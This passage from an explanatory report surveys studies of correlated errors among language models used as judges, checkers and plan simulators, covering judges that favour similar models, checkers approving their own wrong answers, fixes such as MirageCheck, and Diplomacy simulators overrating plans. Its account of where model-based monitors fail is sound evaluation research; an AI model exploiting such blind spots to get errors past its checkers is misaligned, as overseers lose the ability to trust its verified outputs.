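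The table shows four imaginary pairs of models on 100 questions with four options each. Every model is certain of its answers and gets 70 right, so c_exp is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 0.52.

| Pair | Both right | One right | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | Agreement when both wrong | κ_p | One model's errors that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 42 | 3 | 6 | 33% | 0 | 10% |
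| B | 61 | 18 | 7 | 14 | 33% | 0.33 | 23% |
| C | 49 | 42 | 9 | 0 | 100% | 0.13 | 30% |
| D | 61 | 18 | 18 | 3 | 86% | 0.56 | 60% |

The models in pair A make independent errors. Those in pair B tend to fail on the same questions, which only κ_p detects. Those in pair C fail together no more often than chance predicts, but when they do, they always give the same wrong answer. The last column matters most to a developer, because a model that checks another's answers against its own will approve any wrong answer it also gives. Neither measure reliably predicts that column. Pair B has a higher κ_p than pair C, but a checker from pair C would miss more errors.

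When a prediction can only be yes or no, two wrong answers always match, so Kim and colleagues' measure is 100%. In this case, κ_p equals the correlation ρ in the earlier joint-error formula if the two models are equally accurate and assign 100% probability to their answers. Most of the 2026 studies report ρ.

### Developer, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues took their answers from two public leaderboards.

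| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both wrong | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60.0% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than expected by chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A developer who used one of these two models to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

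A regression estimated the effect of each possible cause separately. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared architecture added 7.6. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 5.0 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On Helm, the same increase in accuracy added 13.5 points, while a shared developer added 2.2. Models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures still agreed about 40% of the time on Hugging Face, three times the chance rate, so most of the excess agreement there exists without a shared developer or architecture.

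In another dataset, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. Each model's error was the gap between its rating and a person's. For two average models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. More accurate models again had more similar errors, but sharing a developer made no significant difference.

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers. On both benchmarks, κ_p rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Early results from Mamba models, which use a different architecture, suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to make errors more diverse.

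### Judges that favour similar models

Kim and colleagues also used leading models as judges, which graded other models' answers by comparing them with their own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions, both as multiple choice and in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate κ_p between each model and each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers without an answer key. On average, their scores correlated with κ_p at 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models deserve high scores and also resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending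 on the judge.

Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues compare such results to recruiters preferring candidates like themselves. But the judge may simply have shared the smaller model's false beliefs.

The same study offers a reason to use dissimilar models in training. Small models labelled training examples for larger ones, in 12 pairings on 15 language tasks. The larger model gained more on tasks where the two had made different errors (the correlation between κ_p and the gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy).

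### Nine judges, two votes

Developers often try to correct for one model's mistakes by having several models vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much this helps, using nine models from seven families as judges. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct.

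The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli converted this to an effective number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics,

n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges. For these nine, n_eff was 2.18. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6, so no number of similar judges would amount to three independent votes.

The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, when the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. Two similar datasets and a task comparing pairs of replies gave between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

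Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. That comparison favours people because the same people's labels determined which answers counted as correct.

Adding more judges barely helped. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same kind of data and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They then compared the models' answers with the full spread of human answers, so that choosing a label favoured by 30% of people counted as a smaller error than choosing one favoured by 10%. By that measure the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people, and a measure of how varied the errors were gave 4.2 to 6.5. The panel's right-or-wrong verdicts are therefore worth about two votes, but its answers hold more information about how people disagree.

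A high effective number of votes doesn't guarantee an accurate panel either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on 400 pairs of responses for which the better response was known. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together had only 1.41 effective votes, but their majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak judges had 3.83 effective votes and was right 91.5% of the time.

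### What a second family adds

Three of the 2026 studies compare models from the same family with models from different families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 recent models from nine families. The same-family figure from Hossain and colleagues is based on three Gemini models. The last two columns show n_eff calculated for a pair of models.

| Study | Task | ρ, same family | ρ, different families | Votes from two models, same family | Votes from two models, different families |
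|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| Chen | Mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| Chen | Harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Preferred responses | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.43 | 1.41 |

Choosing the second model from a different family adds at most 0.06 of a vote. Suppose the assistant and the checker are each wrong 20% of the time. With the largest difference in the table, from 0.53 to 0.46, the checker would miss 57% of the assistant's errors instead of 62%.

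Using a different model seems to matter more than choosing one from a different family. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to estimate 529 quantities that can only be worked out roughly. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike in their errors than other models. At these correlations, asking one model twice is equivalent to getting 1.05 independent answers, and asking two different models is equivalent to getting 1.26.

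Different model families may share errors partly because developers train models on other companies' outputs, as happened with Olmo 3. In an experiment in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), fine-tuning a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 using tools raised one measure of its similarity to Claude from 0.59 to 0.72. Its similarity to DeepSeek R1 fell slightly on the same measure. The experiment compared behaviour rather than errors, but it shows that a small amount of training data can make a model behave more like one from another company.

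The most independent pairs combined a strong judge with a weak one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. With measured values in the joint-error formula, if two leading models each have a typical error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, the second would miss about 60% of the first one's errors. A small model with an error rate of 34% would miss about 45%, but it would also reject a third of the first model's right answers, compared with about 4% for the second leading model. These wrong rejections are a serious drawback unless a person or another tool can easily review the rejected answers.

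Average correlations can also obscure questions that every model gets wrong. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. A developer who combined the 67 models' answers by any method would still have got those 17 problems wrong.

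The strongest sign that models make different mistakes comes from professional tasks. In *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise problems in knowledge work without prompting, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 47, but only 26 tasks were passed by both. Each model might catch problems that the other misses, but some of the difference could be luck, since a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Running each model again would show how much.

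### Judges of another kind

Even if language-model judges make similar errors, another kind of system might not share them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model writes no text and returns only a probability for each permitted verdict. All the judges applied the same criteria to the same material, which included chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies that people had already assessed.

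Rao and Callison-Burch then looked at the errors each decision model was most confident about. The language models repeated Jev's verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Larger and more expensive language models repeated the errors too. Passing a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

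The two kinds of judge are more alike than they look, because the Decider is itself a language model, fine-tuned from Qwen3.8-27B. Some of the "errors" may reflect a different standard of marking. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all the language models gave lower marks than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out.

### Hard questions, tempting answers and wrong labels

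Models, like Eckhardt and Lee's programs, can fail together because some questions are hard. Kohli controlled for this by grouping questions according to how much people disagreed about them, then shuffling each model judge's errors within each group. Shuffling would preserve any correlation caused by difficulty, but the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explains little of it. Even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

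Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested 18 models in pairs. For each pair, they estimated a question's difficulty from how often the other 16 models failed it, then calculated how often the pair should fail together at that difficulty. Some pairs failed together significantly more often. Judges with more of these excess shared failures also tended to approve more wrong answers (a correlation of 0.51).

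Models can also share a wrong answer because that option is tempting. Suppose 80% of wrong answers to a question go to one option and 10% to each of two others. Two independent models that both answer wrongly will then pick the same option 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), so the chance rates that Kim and colleagues used are too low for such questions. Kuai and colleagues corrected for this by using other models' wrong answers to estimate how tempting each option was. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) made a similar correction for 38 models on ten benchmarks. Shared wrong answers still exceeded chance by about 0.14 on a scale where 1 is the maximum possible excess. The excess was about half as large for pairs of models whose writing had the least structure in common, judged by how well it compressed together.

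These corrections can remove too much. If every model has wrongly learned that tenants may always withhold rent, a question about it will look hard and the wrong answer will look tempting, so the corrections will subtract the shared error the developer is worried about. They leave only the extra similarity between particular pairs of models. Kohli's method avoids this by basing its measure of difficulty on people rather than models.

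On numerical estimates, the typical answer was wrong by a factor of about 70, so sensible reasoning that narrowly missed the right answer can't explain the results. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, though this pattern accounted for only about 17% of the variation between questions.

Wrong labels in the answer key are a more serious problem for the newest results. If a label is wrong, every model that answers correctly counts as having made the same mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič identified 5.5% of their questions as possible labelling errors, and removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only 5.3%. Hossain and colleagues deliberately reversed up to 10% of their labels, which raised the average correlation from 0.21 to no more than 0.23. But they used weak judges, which were right only 63%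 of the time and so made many mistakes of their own.

Accurate judges make so few mistakes that a few wrong labels can account for most of their apparent errors. If 5% of labels are wrong and three judges' errors are otherwise independent, judges that appear to be 92% accurate will have an error correlation of 0.56, the same as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. For judges that appear to be 63% accurate, the same labels would produce a correlation of only 0.02. Wrong labels would also create a correlation of about 0.1 between the strong and weak judges, slightly above the 0.07 that Hossain and colleagues measured. Labelling errors could therefore account for much of the similarity between the leading models' errors. Having people recheck the questions that all three models got wrong would show how much of it comes from wrong labels.

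### From answers to consequences

Most of these studies used multiple-choice questions or ratings. A simulator writes free text, which allows more ways to be wrong and so might make matching errors rarer. But free text also removes the chance of guessing correctly from a list. When Chen repeated a set of graduate-level science questions without the answer options, every model tested failed on the same 12.7% of them. Errors in the numerical estimates were also strongly correlated, though those had no answer options either.

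Forecasting is closer to what a simulator does. In the Metaculus study described earlier, Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and concluded that the models behave almost like one forecaster. However, each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so some correlation is inevitable. Two forecasters who picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would have errors correlated at 0.75 if half the events happened. The CV ratings have the same problem, because the calculation subtracts one person's rating from every model's.

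Spiro's models did much better than random guessing, so they may well share real errors, but the 0.77 doesn't measure those errors. Comparing the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove the effect of the shared outcome. Combining forecasters can help. On 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best combinations used models that were accurate and made different errors.

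None of these forecasts concerned what happens to someone who follows a model's advice, but a developer could still test for shared errors in the knowledge behind such predictions. In the tenant's case, the developer would ask the assistant and several possible simulators to explain, in free text, when a tenant in each American state may withhold rent, and a housing lawyer would mark the answers. The developer would then compare the simulators by the share of the assistant's wrong answers that each one repeats and the share of the assistant's right answers that each one contradicts. A simulator from another company might do no better than one from the assistant's own model family, and testing for this would do far less harm than finding out through evictions.

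## Whether a model accepts its own mistakes

Most studies of shared errors ask each model the same questions separately and compare the answers. A checker, however, is given an answer and must approve or reject it. Several groups have tested checkers on wrong answers, including the checkers' own.

### Six models check one another

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models that can read images. Each model answered questions about medical images from five datasets and then judged, in a fresh conversation, whether its own answer was correct. On average, the models judged 71.0% of their wrong answers to be correct. They were mistaken in 48.5% of all their verdicts, which is hardly better than guessing.

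These models might simply approve almost anything. To find out, Jin and colleagues gave every wrong answer to all six models without naming its author, which produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. They then fitted a regression with these main terms:

log-odds of approval = checker + author + dataset + own answer.

The first term accounts for some checkers being more lenient than others, and the second for some models' errors being more convincing. Further terms account for differences between individual questions and answers. The last term is the extra approval a wrong answer gets when the checker wrote it.

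Jin and colleagues report this extra approval as an adjusted odds ratio, which would be 1 if authorship made no difference. It ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. If a checker approved another model's wrong answers 60% of the time (odds of 1.5), it would approve its own wrong answers 78% of the time at an odds ratio of 2.32, and 93% of the time at 8.53.

A follow-up used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The last two columns of the table below show how much more often each model approved its own answers than other models' answers, in percentage points.

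| Model | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra approval of own wrong answers | Extra approval of own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Lingshu | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |

On average, the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers, so Jin and colleagues conclude that a general bias toward a model's own answers can't fully explain the result. But the average falls to 3.3 points without Gemma 4.

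A model can produce this pattern without favouring its own writing style. If it approves whatever matches its opinion, it will favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong. A persistent opinion seems the likelier cause here, because the prompt asked for concise answers, which leave little style to recognise. In the quality scores that showed a family preference, by contrast, the judges read much longer texts.

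### Solving the problem again without seeing the answer

A checker might also approve a wrong answer because seeing the answer pulls its judgement towards it, an effect called *anchoring*. To test this, Jin and colleagues gave a model 1,503 questions it had previously got wrong and had it answer them again in a fresh conversation, with only the image and the question.

The new answer contained the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. A stricter analysis, which first rescored the new answers for correctness, gave this breakdown:

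| New answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Same or compatible error | 75.7% |
| Different or unresolved error | 16.0% |
| Correct | 8.3% |

Even on yes-or-no questions, where a model that changes its mind must become right, only 13.9% of the new answers were correct.

Hiding the answer was therefore not much use as a check. On one dataset, Jin and colleagues withdrew a checker's approval whenever the fresh answer disagreed with the original. This cut approval of wrong answers only from 72.5% to 64.9% and raised rejection of right answers from 14.8% to 18.7%.

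An output-blind simulator is similar to the model that solves the problem again. Hiding the advice removes anchoring but doesn't correct any false belief the simulator shares with the assistant. The simulator also gets more information than that model did, because a developer has to tell it which action the person took.

Hiding the advice from the simulator could even make the error harder to notice, because the simulator's prediction then looks like separate confirmation. If the simulator's input includes the advice, a developer may suspect that the prediction merely repeats it.

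However, the 79.0% figure doesn't show how confident the models were in their errors. Answering the same question about the same image is close to repeating the original call. A model that samples with little randomness will tend to repeat its answer even if it gave two options nearly equal probability.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen and Llama models text questions about science and trivia. For each question, they took 15 random samples and the model's most likely answer. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers made the same wrong claim. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Any method that treats agreement between samples as a sign of truth will miss these errors.

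A different model might catch errors that a model makes consistently. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. That is much less overlap than the multiple-choice studies found, but the criterion is strict, and the Llama model is five times larger. Tan and colleagues also trained detectors on a second model's internal activations as it read the answers of Qwen2.5-7B. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random self-consistent error as more likely to be wrong than a random right answer. The second model's size mattered more than its family. Adding one with about 70 billion parameters raised the score from 0.83 to 0.88 if it was a Llama and 0.87 if it was a Qwen, while 3-billion-parameter models raised it to 0.85 and 0.84.

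New information can also help if it is relevant to the question. In a small experiment, Jin and colleagues asked five of their models whether a marked area lay, for example, in the left or right half of a scan. The models answered correctly in 48% of attempts without help, in 57% when told the area's horizontal position, and in 44% when told its vertical position, which was true but irrelevant. A longer description of the tenant's flat would probably be no more useful to a simulator.

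### Five rounds of feedback

Developers often pass a checker's verdict back to the model so it can improve its answer. Jin and colleagues ran this process for five rounds. In each round, the model judged its current answer in a fresh conversation, and the verdict and explanation went into the prompt for the next attempt. The models' weights did not change during the experiment.

Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the process must have spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that started wrong were still wrong at the end, with the checker's approval, and only 1.5% to 5.9% became correct.

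Over the five rounds, 87.7% of the answers that began wrong received at least one mistaken approval. This share can only rise with more rounds, because each round gives a wrong answer another chance to pass, so it exaggerates how much the checker deteriorated. However, a developer who stops at the first approval would accept most of these wrong answers.

### A check that looks for one distinguishing fact

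Jin and colleagues propose a fix, *MirageCheck*, that applies only to answers the checker has approved. It has the same model look for an observation that would distinguish the approved answer from an alternative.

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the approved answer. This produces a rival answer.
2. A separate call sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them. If one answer puts a shadow in the left lung and the other puts it in the right, the question might be which side the shadow is on.
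3. Another call sees only the image and that question, and records what the image shows.
4. A final call sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which is the original. It chooses the answer that the observation supports. The approval stands only if it chooses the original.

The rival answer helps define the question but doesn't count as a vote. On two datasets, counting it as one left verdict accuracy unchanged at 63.0%.

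Across all the models and datasets, MirageCheck approved 39.5% of wrong answers. The best competing method, which has the model describe the image before it sees the proposed answer, approved 58.9%. The paper's abstract gives a smaller reduction of 14.6 points. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose from 57.8% to 61.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so the repaired checker was still poor.

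With MirageCheck, the checker also rejected more right answers. On the dataset PMC-VQA, approval of wrong answers fell from 72.5% to 40.3%, while rejection of right ones rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. At those rates, if 40% of all answers were right, the share of approved answers that are right would rise from 44% to 53%, but the checker would approve only about half of all answers instead of three-quarters. Rejecting the same number of answers at random lowered balanced accuracy, so MirageCheck did more than make the checker stricter. On the two datasets with full records, it averaged about nine model calls per answer.

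In the feedback experiment, MirageCheck kept accuracy at 41.3% after five rounds and cut the share of wrong answers that ever received approval to 42.7%. It prevented the decline but didn't make repeated correction useful. It also failed with MedGemma, the model most prone to approving its own errors, whose rate of mistaken approvals rose on three of the five datasets.

### The same error under another name

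A model may be able to correct an error but leave it in place because it appears in the model's own reply. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

With errors inserted into school mathematics problems, 14 models that don't reason at length before answering reached the right answer 88.1% of the time when the error was the user's. When it was in their own reply, they did so only 18.3% of the time. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

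1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message).

The relative drop in success on inserted errors averaged 64.5% across the models and three sets of problems. This doesn't mean that 64.5% of the mistakes a model makes by itself survive checking.

Tsui also tested models on their own natural mistakes, with very different results. When their own uncorrected errors appeared in a user's message, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This difference supports Han's advice to measure a checker's blind spots on the assistant's own errors.

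The blind spot on inserted errors seems fairly easy to remove. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and models trained to reason at length had little or none. Tsui attributes it to training examples that rarely show a model correcting itself. The experiment can't separate a model's sense of authorship from the error's position in the conversation, so Tsui limits the claim to the effect of conversational role.

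A fresh conversation may not help newer models much. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. The model found 27% of them when it reviewed the text in a new session and 28% in the original session. A second review in the original session found 23%. The study is small, and its results varied a lot between runs.

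Tsui's inserted errors and Jin and colleagues' repeated ones therefore have different causes and need different remedies. If a model corrects an error once it is attributed to someone else, the model had the knowledge but failed to use it, so a separate call or a prompt to reconsider may be enough. If the model repeats the error in a fresh conversation with the answer hidden, it probably lacks the knowledge or can't extract it from the image, so it needs new evidence or a better checker. For the small models in these two studies, changing the context corrected at most about a tenth of natural errors.

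A consequence simulator usually runs in a separate call, so it should avoid most of the blind spot that Tsui found. The blind spot might remain if one model gives advice and then writes the outcome in the same conversation.

### Proofs, puzzles and facts

Stronger models can check some kinds of work well. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent competition problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions and also served as checkers. GPT-5 was the best checker, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps.

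Gemini was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. This may be because its errors were subtle rather than because it tends to accept its own mistakes, since GPT-5 also caught Gemini's errors least reliably. The author term in Jin and colleagues' regression corrects for how hard each model's errors are to catch, whereas Pandit and colleagues compare unadjusted rates. All three checkers, including Claude, caught Claude's errors most reliably. These results don't show that frontier models generally tend to accept their own errors.

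All three models were also more accurate at judging their own steps than at writing them. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a checker that approved every step would score the same as the solver, because it would agree with the mathematicians on exactly the steps that are correct. A higher score shows only that the checker rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

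Weak checkers approved almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B's scores imply that it caught only about 10% of the wrong steps. Models that were better at solving such problems were generally better at checking them, which suggests that checkers missed errors because they didn't understand the mathematics. Reasoning for longer raised gpt-oss-20B's score from 59.7 to 70.9, on a scale where guessing gets 50. A majority vote over up to 16 quick checks made almost no difference.

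Whether checking is easier than solving depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured *verifier gain*, the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics gave larger gains than questions about science, society or everyday knowledge. A model can check a filled-in Sudoku grid by applying the rules, but checking a fact requires much the same knowledge as stating it.

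Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking those of their own family, and most from checking those of other families. The gain from self-checking is small partly because a model that is already right 90% of the time can improve by at most 10 points. Some reasoning models also check their work as they write it, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. But neither point explains why checkers approved more wrong answers when the other model's solutions resembled their own. This happened both within and between families, so a developer should measure similarity rather than rely on family names. Lu and colleagues count a base model and its instruction-tuned version as separate families, so their family averages don't isolate the effect of a shared base model.

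### From images and proofs to advice

Predicting what happens to a tenant is more like answering a factual question than checking a Sudoku grid. It depends on knowledge of the local law and how landlords tend to behave, which the assistant also needed to give good advice. Self-checking therefore probably improves advice less than it improves mathematics. The 71.0% approval rate doesn't carry over directly either, because it comes from small models reading medical images. In a smaller comparison, Jin and colleagues found that models approved wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones.

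MirageCheck would also be harder to use for advice. It needs the evidence to be in the image, and Jin and colleagues say it doesn't cover questions that depend on information from elsewhere. For the tenant, the distinguishing question might be whether a court in that state can evict someone who withheld rent because of a broken boiler. A model that answers from memory may repeat the false belief. The method could work if the third step used the statute or recent court records, but no document can show what a particular landlord will do.

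The experiments also sort answers into right and wrong, which a developer often can't do with a forecast. If a simulator predicts a 70% chance that the landlord will make a repair and the landlord files for eviction instead, the forecast may still have been sound. To repeat Jin and colleagues' test on advice, researchers would need groups of similar cases with recorded outcomes. They could then count a simulator as wrong when its predicted success rate for a plan was well above the actual rate, and test whether this happened more often with plans the same model had recommended.

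## Running simulated plans in the real environment

Advice about landlords seldom comes with recorded outcomes, but researchers can check a move in a game or a command to a computer by carrying it out. They can have an agent make plans in a simulator, run the same plans in the real environment and compare the success rates.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with the board game Diplomacy. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture territories called supply centres. They write their orders in secret, and a program called the engine then resolves all the orders together using fixed rules. The engine can therefore compute the result of any orders, including ones nobody has played. As with the tenant and the landlord, the result of a move depends heavily on what other people do.

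### Predicting the board with and without the other players' orders

The simulator was a language model that read the current board and wrote the next one. In one version of the task, it received every player's orders and only had to apply the rules. In the other, it received only one player's orders and also had to predict what the other six would do, which is the situation an agent is always in when it chooses its next move.

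The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 20,000 examples from either Polymarket or human Diplomacy games, predicted the whole Diplomacy board correctly. The last row gives the result for a simple rule that carries out the player's own orders and leaves everyone else's units where they are.

| Predictor | All phases | Movement phases | Retreat and building phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, all orders known | 65.1% | 30.8% | 100.0% |
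| Model, own orders known | 20.8% | 1.8% | 40.0% |
| Simple rule, own orders known | 7.7% | 1.9% | 13.6% |

In movement phases, where players' orders conflict, the model was no better than the simple rule unless it knew the other players' orders. More training data taught it the rules of the game but very little about its opponents. With 320,000 examples, accuracy rose to 93.8% when the model knew all the orders, but only to 24.4% when it didn't.

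Whole-board accuracy is a strict measure, because one misplaced unit makes the entire board wrong. DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, predicted 45.9% of the other players' orders correctly, but its predictions produced the right board in only 0.1% of movement phases. A more lenient score, which counts units individually, fell from 97.7 to 84.3 when the model lost access to the other players' orders. Copying the old board scores 81.5, so the model lost most of its advantage over copying on this measure too.

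Ni and colleagues also tested predictions of prices on Polymarket. Qwen3-8B predicted whether a price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour with 65.5% accuracy when given every trader's orders, and 60.2% when given only one trader's. Adding the other traders' orders raised the accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B by about 22 percentage points when that one trader did nothing, but by only about one point when that trader placed a large order. Information about other people's actions helps most when those actions drive the outcome, as the landlord's do once the tenant has stopped paying.

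### Success inside the model and in the engine

Polymarket has no engine that can replay history with different trades, so Ni and colleagues tested whole plans only in Diplomacy. DipNet played one country for ten phases from each of 500 starting boards, against opponents also controlled by DipNet. A game was a success if the country finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with. In the engine, DipNet succeeded 65.0% of the time.

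DipNet then played from the same boards, with each language model simulating the game. Afterwards, the researchers replayed its orders in the engine, where the opponents could respond to the real board.

| Simulator | Orders it received | Success inside the simulator | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Own only | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Own only | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6-Luna | Own only | 61.0% | 38.0% |
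| Qwen3-8B | All | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Sol | All | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | All | 18.2% | 34.2% |

Optimism explains only part of Qwen3-8B's drop from 82.8% to 42.2%. The same player succeeded 65.0% of the time in the engine, so the simulator overstated its chances by about 18 points. The remaining 23 points come from replaying a fixed list of orders written for imagined boards. In the real game the units were soon in different places and some orders were no longer legal, so a player who could see the real board would have changed the plan.

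By this measure, GPT-6-Luna was slightly pessimistic even when it had to predict the opponents' moves. All the simulators were pessimistic when they were given everyone's orders, partly because the researchers counted a game as a failure if the simulator produced an impossible board, which GPT-6-Luna often did. They applied the same rule when the opponents' orders were hidden, so it can't explain the optimism there.

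As in the tenant stories where the landlord always makes the repair, the optimism probably arises because the simulator writes one likely board and leaves out less likely threats. Suppose three neighbours each have a 30% chance of attacking. The best single guess for each is that it won't attack, so the simulator shows a peaceful turn, but the chance that none of them attacks is only 0.7³, or 34%. Over ten phases, a country surrounded by such neighbours would keep its supply centres far more easily in the simulator than in the game. Ni and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but they recommend planning against a range of possible moves by opponents instead of a single prediction.

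### Choosing the most overrated plan

Agents often simulate several plans and pick the one with the best predicted result. In another Diplomacy experiment, the agent considered up to ten sets of orders in each movement phase and chose the one with the highest predicted score, based mainly on supply centres. When the simulator was given all the opponents' orders, the agent won more supply centres by considering more candidates. With ten candidates, a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 examples was almost as useful as the engine.

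When the same simulator had to predict the opponents' orders, the agent gained almost nothing from more candidates. The simulator's predicted gain kept rising as the number of candidates grew to 32, but the real gain did not.

A simulator doesn't need to be optimistic on average for this to happen. Suppose a tenant has several plans, each with a 50% chance of success. For each plan, the simulator is equally likely to forecast 30% or 70%, so its average error is zero. The tenant picks the plan with the highest forecast. That forecast is 70% unless the simulator has underrated every plan, which happens with probability (½)^B if there are B plans and the errors are independent. The average forecast for the chosen plan is therefore

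70 − 40·(½)^B.

| Plans considered | Average forecast for the chosen plan | Real chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 50% |
| 10 | almost 70% | 50% |

Real plans differ in quality, so choosing the highest forecast usually brings some benefit. If the plans' true values and the simulator's errors are independent and follow normal distributions, the share of the predicted gain that is real is

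V/(V + E),

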